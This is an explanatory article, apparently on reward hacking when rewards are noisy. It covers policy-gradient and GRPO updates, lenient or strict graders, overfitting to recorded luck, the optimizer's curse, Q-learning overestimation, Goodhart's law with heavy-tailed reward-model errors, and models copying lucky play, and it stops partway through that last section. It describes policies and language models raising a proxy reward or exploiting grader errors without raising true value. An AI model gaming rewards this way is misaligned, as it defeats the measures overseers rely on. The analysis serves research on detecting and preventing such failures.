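# Reward hacking under noisy rewards: how policies overfit to chance

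## Noisy outcomes, luck and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. In many tasks the reward depends partly on luck, such as which cards are dealt or how share prices move next week. The program can therefore learn habits that earned high rewards by chance and have no lasting value.

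Suppose two trading rules, A and B, each earn nothing on average over the long run. Last month A made 4% and B lost 4%. A learner that has been choosing between them by coin flip uses last month's results to shift towards A, which looks like progress but doesn't raise its expected return.

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions, such as "A half the time, B half the time". In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. A trajectory is a recorded run of situations, actions and rewards, and its realised return is the total reward in it, including the effects of luck. The expected return is the average return the same policy would get over all possible chance events. Rule A had a realised return of 4% last month, but its expected return is zero. The goal is a high expected return, but the learner observes only realised returns.

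### How a policy learns from a return

Many training methods, including the common ones for language models, use a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, boils the update down to two factors: how good the outcome was, and which way to move the policy to make the action more likely. Written as one step of learning:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

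Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action the policy took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave to that action. $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, the gradient term is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The score $\hat{A}$ is positive if things went well, which makes the action more likely, and negative if they went badly. In the simplest version, $\hat{A}$ is the realised return, and the formula has no term for why that return was high.

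In the trading case, let $\theta$ be the log-odds of choosing A, set the step size to 0.1 and count returns in percentage points. One update on last month's results moves the probability of choosing A from 50% to about 55%, whichever rule the learner tried. Ten updates on that same month move it to roughly 84%. If each update instead uses a new month, in which A and B are equally likely to win, the updates cancel on average, though the probability can still drift a fair distance from 50% in any single run.

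Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average return of a batch of trials. The score then estimates the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average in the same situation. Lambert shows that a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic. However, subtracting a baseline does not remove luck from any particular return. If A made 4% by luck and the average was zero, the estimated advantage is still 4.

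Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline by comparing answers with each other. Shao and colleagues proposed it in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains that it dispenses with the extra network that other methods train to predict returns. The language model writes $G$ answers to one prompt, each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

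$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the $G$ answers and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of their spread. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can amplify noise in the rewards. Suppose four answers propose portfolios that return +10%, 0, 0 and −10%. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Returns of +0.1%, 0, 0 and −0.1% produce the same advantages, so a trivial difference that could easily be chance changes the policy as much as a large one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) mention a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division. They also note that a group whose answers all earn the same reward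 produces no update. Chance can also affect every answer in a group at once. If eight answers to one prompt forecast tomorrow's rain, the same day's weather determines all eight rewards.

### Outcome noise, verifier error and the wrong measure

A reward can mislead a learner for quite different reasons, and people often run them together.

Outcome noise is randomness in the world that changes a correctly measured reward. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) illustrates it with a lottery in which two people pick their favourite numbers and one wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, and the prize was measured correctly, but both tickets had the same expected value. The paper splits a return into the policy's average return, the effect of the agent's own actions (skill), and the effect of moves by an imaginary second player called nature (luck). Only the luck part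 is outcome noise. Variation that comes from the agent picking its actions at random counts as skill, because the agent's actions caused it.

Verifier error is a mistake by the program, model or person that grades the agent. It matters most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a language model's output is scored on a checkable result, such as the final answer to a maths problem. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Graders can also be too lenient. Some language models acting as judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon. In all of these cases, the correct answer was fixed and the grade was wrong.

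Reward hacking can also occur without bad luck or a faulty counter, when a reward measures the wrong thing with perfect accuracy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting "powerups" and ignored the race track. The designers wanted the boat to race but rewarded something else.

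Repeating a trial is a decent way to tell these problems apart. Someone who plays the winning lottery numbers again will almost certainly not win. A text-matching checker that rejected "0.5" will reject it again, although a judge that errs at random might accept it next time. The boat will circle and score well in each of a thousand runs. More trials therefore help against outcome noise but do very little for a checker with a consistent fault or a badly chosen target. Real rewards often mix these problems. For example, a trading agent's reward is both noisy and wrong if it is based on profit before fees.

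### Fresh noise and reused noise

Outcome noise can do lasting damage or merely slow learning, depending largely on whether the chance events are new each time.

Suppose a casino lets a player bet on the next roll of a fair die. A correct call wins 4 units and a wrong call loses 1, so each bet loses a sixth of a unit on average and the best policy is not to bet. The die is rolled again for every bet, so an agent training on this game gets new noise each time. A lucky run of sixes may lead it to call six for a while, but later rolls counteract this, and the average loss becomes clear over thousands of bets.

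Now suppose the casino records sixty rolls and trains the agent on the recording repeatedly, so that the noise is reused. Each face should come up ten times in sixty rolls, but the most common face typically comes up about 14 times. If that face is six, a policy of always calling six wins 14 × 4 and loses 46 × 1 on the recording, a profit of 10. On sixty new rolls, the same policy loses 10 on average. An agent that can tell which roll it has reached can earn 240 on the recording by memorising the whole list, but it also loses 10 on average on new rolls. More training on the recording does not help, because every pass rewards the same chance results.

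A fixed price history has the same problem as the recording. Ten years of share prices reflect both real economic forces and chance events that will not recur, and an agent that trades through those years a thousand times sees the same chance events each time. Hiding the dates may not stop it from memorising them, because a company's name or an unusual price level can identify the episode. Live trading would supply fresh noise, but only in real time.

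Policies can overfit to chance even when the randomness looks fresh. If a software die restarts from the same seed in every game, its rolls repeat and are perfectly predictable. Choosing the best scorer among many policies also favours the lucky ones, even if each policy had its own rolls.

### Does overfitting to chance count as reward hacking?

Reward hacking usually means raising the measured reward without raising, or while lowering, what the reward was meant to measure. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Take an environment, a set of policies and two reward functions, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

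$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and the true reward can rank two policies in opposite orders. For example, a cleaning robot might work in a house with three equally important rooms but have a proxy reward that counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and has a true value of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 but has a true value of 2. Switching from those two rooms to the attic therefore raises the robot's proxy reward but leaves the house dirtier.

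What the definition implies about luck depends on which reward is taken as the proxy. At the live table, the proxy is the payout and the true reward is the average payout. Since $J$ is an expectation, the luck averages out, both rewards rank every policy identically, and nothing is hackable. On the recording, let $J_2$ use the sixty recorded payouts and $J_1$ the true averages. Staying out scores zero under both, while always calling six scores +10 under $J_2$ and −10 under $J_1$. The rankings disagree, so the pair is hackable under a strict reading of the definition. The best argument for calling this reward hacking is that the return on a sample is a proxy for the expected return, and the agent has raised the proxy at the expense of the expected return. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way for language models that learn from lucky market returns.

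The case against calling this reward hacking is that nobody can point to a flaw in the reward, since a correct call really does win 4. A statistician would call the result ordinary overfitting and ask for more rolls, which would eventually bring the recorded payouts close to the true averages without any change to the payout rule. In the boat example, running more races would not fix the problem. Meeting the formal definition is also weak evidence, because almost everything meets it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one of them is constant. Nearly any finite sample differs slightly from the truth and is therefore hackable in this sense, including many on which a learner would do perfectly well. The paper describes its definitions as conservative.

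Laidlaw and colleagues propose a rival definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Optimising the proxy is then reward hacking if it leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Under Laidlaw's definition, the agent that memorised the recording is hacking, provided the base policy skipped a good share of the bets. The learner that drifted to trading rule A is not hacking under either definition, because A is no worse than B. If A had slightly higher trading fees, the learner could count as hacking under both.

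On balance, the name "reward hacking" is defensible when noise is reused, because the policy can exploit a fixed record, but it is misleading when the noise is fresh. Even with reused noise, the name leads people to look for a loophole in the reward when the problem is too little data.

### Skinner's pigeons

The idea that chance rewards can create useless habits long predates reinforcement learning software. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct rituals. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums. Skinner attributed the rituals to accidental reinforcement.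 A bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it does that more, which makes it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next feeding. After the food stopped, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before the habit faded.

This is close to a policy-gradient update with no baseline. Food is always a positive score, so it reinforces whatever behavior preceded it. A learner with an accurate baseline would not respond the same way, because when food arrives on schedule regardless of what the learner does, the reward equals the baseline and every action has zero advantage.

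Later researchers disputed whether the birds learned as Skinner thought. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner's report omits details needed to check his account: the number of sessions and how closely each response preceded the food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded those details for four birds that received food regardless of their behaviour. In the first few sessions, three of the four mostly kept their heads in the food opening, so food most often followed that behaviour. On Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and the birds began pecking at the wall instead. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, used Skinner's 15-second interval and found that their four birds behaved almost identically, although accidental reinforcement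 should produce different rituals in different birds. All four bobbed and stepped along the wall that held the feeder, and none pecked at it. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food brings out parts of the pigeon's natural feeding behaviour.

Skinner stood by his observation in a later passage from *Upon Further Reflection*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes. He wrote that he was "quite sure of my original observation" and had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. These demonstrations support the observation more than the explanation, because an audience watching one bird cannot tell whether other birds would do the same.

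Skinner's explanation may still be partly right. In *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) first fed three pigeons on a timer, then trained them to raise their heads into an invisible target zone near the back of the chamber, and then returned to the timer. After 20 to 33 further sessions, all three still tended to head towards the target, although this no longer produced food, and then went back to the feeder wall before the next meal. Past reinforcement affected the early part of each interval much more than the seconds just before food, where Skinner's account predicts the strongest effect.

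## Mathematical analysis: when noise averages out and when a policy learns it

Noise drawn independently for each reward slows policy-gradient learning but does not bias it, as long as a few conditions hold. Most of the ways a policy can overfit to chance break one of those conditions.

### Why fresh noise averages out

Take a single situation in which the policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a)$ and receives the reward $r = \mu_a + \varepsilon$. Here $\mu_a$ is the action's true average reward and $\varepsilon$ is luck. If the luck averages zero for every action, the expected return is

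$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\big(\mu_a + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid a]\big) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\mu_a$$

The noise has dropped out, so the best policy is the same as in a world without luck. The learner's update is also right on average. With a baseline $b$, one trial gives the gradient estimate $g = (\mu_a + \varepsilon - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$. The baseline contributes nothing on average, so

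$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \nabla J(\theta) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid a] = \nabla J(\theta)$$

The noise adds $\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon^2\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\|^2\big]$ to the variance of $g$. Averaging over $N$ independent trials divides this added variance by $N$.

A standard result from optimisation theory, which Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) quote in *Beyond variance reduction*, puts a price on the extra variance. If $L$ limits how sharply the gradient of $J$ can change, one step of size $\alpha$ satisfies

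$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] - J(\theta_t) \;\ge\; \Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\,\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[g]$$

The progress term grows with $\alpha$, and the noise penalty grows with $\alpha^2$. A small enough step therefore makes progress on average, however noisy the rewards are, if their variance is finite.

Averaging out the noise can take many trials. Suppose action A is worth 1 point more than action B, the policy picks each half the time, and the reward noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If $\theta$ is the log-odds of A and the baseline is accurate, each trial gives a gradient estimate of 0.25 in A's favour plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The estimate from a single trial favours A only 52% of the time. The average of 400 trials does so 84% of the time, and the average of 1,600 trials about 98% of the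 time.

The argument needs four things:

- The chance events have to be new at each update. After one pass over a recording, the policy already depends on the recorded luck, and the actions it now prefers are disproportionately the ones that were lucky there.
- The luck has to average zero for every action. An average that is the same for all actions is harmless, because it acts like a baseline. A grader that tends to overrate long answers, on the other hand, adds a different average to different actions and changes which policy looks best.
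- The reward has to enter the update unaltered. Suppose a bet loses 1 unit 99% of the time and wins 149 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.5. If the trainer caps rewards at 10 to tame the noise, the same bet loses 0.89 on average. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also alters the reward.
- The variance has to stay bounded while the policy changes, and the learner has to keep trying the alternatives. A policy that is nearly certain of its choice can violate both.

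### Picking the best score from a fixed sample

Suppose a trainer scores each of $n$ policies on $m$ recorded outcomes. Policy $i$ has true average return $\mu_i$, and its score $\bar X_i$ is its average return on the record. Each score taken alone is unbiased, since $\mathbb{E}[\bar X_i] = \mu_i$, but the highest score is a biased estimate of the true return of the policy that earned it.

The proof takes two steps. Whatever the outcomes, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy $j$, so $\max_i \bar X_i \ge \bar X_j$. Taking expectations gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i \bar X_i] \ge \mu_j$ for every $j$, including the best one:

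$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \bar X_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i$$

When bad luck lowers the best policy's score, another policy can score highest instead, but nothing similar offsets good luck. The trainer picks policy $\hat\imath$, whose true value $\mu_{\hat\imath}$ can't exceed that of the best policy. So the highest score tends to be above the best policy's true value, while $\mu_{\hat\imath}$ is at or below it.

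For a worked case, take 100 policies that are all equally good. Each outcome has a standard deviation of 10, and the trainer scores every policy on 25 outcomes of its own. The average of 25 outcomes has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, so the winner looks $2.5 \times 2 = 5$ points better than it is. The same calculation for other numbers of policies and outcomes gives these gaps:

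| Policies compared | 25 outcomes each | 100 outcomes each | 2,500 outcomes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

For normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n / m}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many outcomes. The bound grows slowly with the number of policies, so squaring that number requires only about twice as many outcomes to keep the bound the same. But a neural network can represent a very large number of policies. A network with enough memory can represent all of the roughly $5 \times 10^{46}$ possible lists of calls for the casino's recording of sixty die rolls. Many networks behave almost identically, so the effective number of policies is smaller than the raw count, but there is no simple way to determine it.

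If all the policies are equally good, a gap of 5 points does no harm in itself, because the winner is as good as any other. It does harm when someone acts on the score. Suppose all 100 policies lose 3 points on average and the trainer could also choose to do nothing. The winner's score averages +2, and at least one policy scores above zero 99.9% of the time, so the trainer almost always deploys a policy that loses 3 points on average instead of doing nothing.

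Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. With three equally good options, the winner's true value falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and with ten by 1.54. Smith and Winkler also considered options whose estimates share some of their error. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always match, the bias disappears. Policies tested on one price history share much of their luck, since a rising market lifts every policy that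 holds stocks, and only the luck that differs between policies inflates the winner's result.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, but it doesn't shrink as fast as Smith and Winkler first thought. They spaced the true values of three options evenly and measured the spacing in standard deviations of the estimates. In their correction (2007), the average disappointment is 0.54 at a spacing of 1, where the best option is chosen 73% of the time, and 0.21 at a spacing of 2, where it is chosen 92% of the time. The original paper reported disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

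The same inequality appears in other fields. Roboticists call it simulation optimization bias. In trading, it inflates the Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) of whichever strategy did best on past prices.

### The maximum inside Q-learning

The bias can also arise inside a learning algorithm that receives fresh noise at every step. Q-learning, a method that predates deep neural networks, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it moves that estimate towards the reward $r$ plus the value of the best action in the next situation $s'$:

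$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The update uses the maximum of several noisy estimates as the best action's value, and this maximum tends to be too high. The error then carries over into the estimate for the previous situation, which enters the next maximum.

Van Hasselt (2010) demonstrated this with roulette in *Double Q-learning*. The learner could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing for a reward of zero. The discount factor was 0.95. A bet's true value is about −5 cents, because the best action afterwards is to stop. After 100,000 trials, each updating every action, Q-learning with a learning rate of $1/n$ valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. A learning rate that falls more slowly, $1/n^{0.8}$, reduced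 the estimates to about $9.60.

A rough calculation shows why so many trials helped so little in van Hasselt's set-up. In the early trials some bet has usually just won big, and the maximum in the update rule spreads that bet's estimate to all the others. Once every bet has roughly the same inflated value $Q$, an update at trial $n$ lowers it by only about $0.05\,Q/n$, so $Q$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.05}$. Ten times as many trials remove 11% of the error, and halving it takes about a million times as many. Under mild conditions Q-learning does reach the right values in the limit, so fresh noise averages out here too, but far too slowly to be useful.

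Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two tables of estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and trains them on separate experience. To update $Q^A$, the algorithm finds the action that looks best according to $Q^A$ but takes that action's value from $Q^B$:

$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')\big) - Q^A(s,a)\Big]$$

Luck that made an action look good in one table does not affect its value in the other. In the roulette game, the double version converged much faster. However, it can underestimate the value of the best action. If the first table picks the wrong action, the second gives a fair value for that action, which is below the value of the best one. Van Hasselt proves that the underestimate disappears when all the actions are equally good.

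An agent can make better decisions without having accurate value estimates, as van Hasselt's second experiment shows. The agent crossed a small grid in which each step gave a random reward of −12 or +10, an average of −1, and reaching the goal gave +5. Double Q-learning received much more reward per step than Q-learning, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was hardly any more accurate. An error that inflates the values of all actions equally doesn't change their ranking. In roulette, the error led to worse decisions because it inflated the value of every action except walking away.

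*Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms. Splitting the data can also be used when choosing among whole policies. A trainer can select a policy on one set of outcomes and score it on another, which removes the selection bias from the reported score but doesn't improve a policy that was selected because of luck.

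### Committing before the value is known

Policy-gradient methods don't need a maximum, and their updates can be right on average, but an individual training run can still go badly wrong. Chung and colleagues show this with a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms. One arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The learner uses the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes larger updates for actions the policy rarely takes. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the better arm and $\theta$ its log-odds, the gradient estimate is

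$$g = \begin{cases} (1-b)/p & \text{with probability } p \\ b/(1-p) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The average of $g$ is 1 for any baseline $b$, so the average $\theta$ over many runs climbs steadily towards the better arm. But with a baseline of −1, both rewards exceed the baseline, so the learner raises the probability of whichever arm it tries. Chung and colleagues ran this 100 times for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the worthless arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

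A run can get stuck permanently because the probability of trying the better arm shrinks so quickly. Suppose it halves at every step, starting at one half. The chance of never trying the better arm is then $(1-\tfrac12)(1-\tfrac14)(1-\tfrac18)\cdots$, or about 29%. If the probability instead fell as $\tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14$ and so on, the product would go to zero and the learner would eventually try the better arm. The variance of $g$ is $(1-p-b)^2/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. With $b=-1$, it rises from 9 at $p=\tfrac12$ to about 400 at $p=0.01$, and it keeps growing without bound as $p$ approaches zero. The step-size argument no longer applies because it requires a fixed bound on the variance.

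The rewards in this example are fixed, so chance affects only which arm the learner tries. Noisy rewards can start the same feedback loop. If an inferior action happens to give high rewards the first few times, a learner with large steps may come to choose it almost every time before more typical rewards can correct the policy.

A good baseline helps, but the one with the lowest variance isn't necessarily good. With three arms that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues prove that the lowest-variance baseline can leave the learner stuck on the 0.7 arm. That baseline can drop below 0.7, and the updates then reinforce the 0.7 arm whenever the learner picks it. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best arm with certainty, despite the higher variance. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly finds that the natural policy gradient converges to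 the best policy when the baseline is the policy's average return, a common choice. It converges because the baseline makes the updates less aggressive, even though the variance remains unbounded.

It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary policy gradients. Their updates shrink as the policy becomes certain, and Chung and colleagues prove that on the two-armed problem these methods converge to the better arm. In practice, a run with a low baseline may still stay near the wrong arm for a very long time. The theory doesn't cover tasks with many steps, but an experiment in a grid of four rooms gave the same pattern. Agents with low baselines settled on a policy sooner and earned less, and those with the lowest baselines never reached any of the three goals in time, even though the researchers had given them exact action values.

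The more dependable fix is to keep trying every action. Chung and colleagues let a separate policy choose the actions and corrected for this by reweighting the results, a technique called importance sampling. They prove that the learner then finds the best action even with random rewards, provided that the rewards are bounded and the separate policy's probability of choosing its least likely action falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps. The drawback is that many trials go to actions that are probably bad.

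### Bad luck and the hot stove

Besides committing early to a lucky action, a learner that chooses its own data can wrongly avoid an unlucky one. It usually discovers when it has overrated an action, because it takes that action more often, but it avoids an action it has underrated and so doesn't correct the mistake. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after a cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold stoves too. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, describes the consequence as a bias against the risky option when people choose between two options from experience.

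In a small example of this bias, an option pays +10 or −10 with equal probability, so its mean payoff is zero. A learner tries it once, tries it again only if the first payoff was positive, and estimates its value as the average of the payoffs seen. Half of all learners stop at −10, a quarter win twice and end at +10, and a quarter win then lose and end at 0. The average estimate is $-5 + 2.5 + 0 = -2.5$, although every payoff was drawn independently with a mean of zero. With payoffs of ±20, the average estimate would be −5. A learner whose estimate matched the average in either case would prefer a safe option that always pays −1.

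Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a bad first impression only makes the learner try the option less often, without giving it up completely. The bias grows with the variance of the payoffs and vanishes in the long run if the learner keeps sampling. Even among ideal Bayesian learners, whose beliefs are correct on average, most underrate the option. Those who had bad luck early hold mildly negative beliefs based on little data, while a smaller number hold strongly positive beliefs based on more data.

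The evidence from people is mixed. Denrell cites good experimental support at the level of individuals. But Biele, Erev and Ert, in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found that their typical participant did not learn to avoid risk when the payoffs changed over time. The mixed evidence matters less for software, where a designer chooses how the learner responds to a loss and the effect can be calculated from that choice.

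Noise can make an option look better or worse than it is, depending on how the learner gets its data. When a trainer scores every policy on the same fixed record and trusts the highest score, noisy policies are the most likely to win undeservedly. A live learner gets new evidence about an option only by using it, and it neglects options that look bad, so it tends to end up underrating noisy ones. An agent trained on old prices might therefore be too bold, and one that learned from live trading too timid.

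### Heavy tails and Goodhart's law

So far the noise has mostly been normal or bounded. A policy's gain from optimizing a noisy score also depends on how common extreme errors are.

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) with separating four mechanisms behind it. Regressional Goodhart, the closest of the four to plain noise, occurs whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. Someone who picks basketball players by height alone will get players who are better than average but not as good as their height suggests.

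In the simplest model, the score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error. If both are normal with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}\;u$$

Suppose the 100 policies with 25 outcomes each now have true values that differ with a standard deviation of 2, the same as the noise in their scores. The winner's score is about 7.1 above the average policy, and its true value is about 3.5 above it. Half of its apparent advantage is luck, but taking the top scorer is still a very good way to choose a policy. In the earlier example, where all the policies were equally good, all of the winner's advantage was luck.

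The formula also suggests multiplying every score by that fraction to correct it. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind, which removes the curse if the assumed spread of true values is right. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply that spread. Using the same fraction for all options leaves the ranking unchanged, so the correction matters mainly for deciding whether the winner is good enough to use. When some scores are noisier than others, the correction can also change which option wins.

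Under the normal model, pushing the score higher always raises the true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) draws this conclusion but then reports experiments in which the true reward eventually fell as the proxy rose. Either the errors in those experiments had a different distribution or something other than independent noise caused the fall.

The tails of the error make the difference. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

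$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

If the true value and the error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to combine a true value of 5 with an error of 5 as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. If the error instead exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x$ of at least 1, a true value of 0 with an error of 10 becomes more than 30,000 times as likely as the even split, so when errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is mostly evidence of a very large error.

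Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turn this into theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose a selector accepts only policies whose score is at least $t$, and let $t$ grow. The error and the true value are independent, and the true value has a finite mean. If the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, then

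$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

The selection ends up achieving nothing. This result assumes that $t^p \Pr(V > t)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero for some $p > 1$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. If instead $\Pr(X > t+1)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero, as it does for normal errors, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted policies grows without bound. Exponential errors give an intermediate result. With a mean error of 1 and standard normal true values, the average true value of the accepted policies levels off at one standard deviation above the starting point.

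Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains against a reward model, a network fitted to human judgements. Developers commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. They hope that a model that stays close to the original can't exploit the reward model's errors very much.

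This fails when errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can move a tiny probability onto outputs with enormous errors. Take again an error that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Raising that probability to $1/t$ increases the average score by about 1 or more and adds a divergence of roughly $(\ln t)/t$, which is under 0.007 at $t = 1{,}000$ and about 0.00001 at a million. For an error whose tail falls like $e^{-t}$, the divergence from the same change approaches 1 as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence. When true value is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the original, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

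Such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to rise together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with up to 7 billion parameters, and mostly found none. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, although one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 while producing a divergence of about 13. These results are decent evidence about the two small reward models but rather weak evidence about anything else. The favourable theorems also require the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice.

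Later work, including *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), has tried to relax that assumption. Without it, optimisation can do harm as well as waste effort. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies.

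The fresh-noise argument still holds. In the theorem about KL divergence, errors belong to particular outputs, so a policy that repeats an output receives the same error again, whereas a lottery is drawn afresh each time. Heavy-tailed luck does make averages settle slowly, and if its variance is infinite, the step-size guarantee fails. But a policy can exploit that luck only when the trainer reuses the draws or selects on them, because the jackpot is then tied to a particular recorded action. Bounded rewards, such as 1 or 0 for a maths problem, rule out the catastrophic case altogether. Trading profits have no upper limit, so this protection doesn't apply to them.

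## Experiments in games: copying lucky play and separating skill from luck

The casino's recording misled agents because it held only sixty rolls, and a longer one would have misled them less. But *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a popular kind of agent that learns from luck no matter how many records it has.

### Agents that copy successful play

These agents learn only from a fixed set of recorded games. The best-known example, Decision Transformer (2021), uses the same kind of neural network as a language model. It learns to predict a recorded player's action from the situation and the return the player went on to earn. After training, a user enters a high target return, and the agent does what recorded players usually did in games that ended with that return.

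This method is sensible if the game has no randomness, because the same moves always lead to the same result. But in a game of chance, the recorded player may have made a bad move and been lucky.

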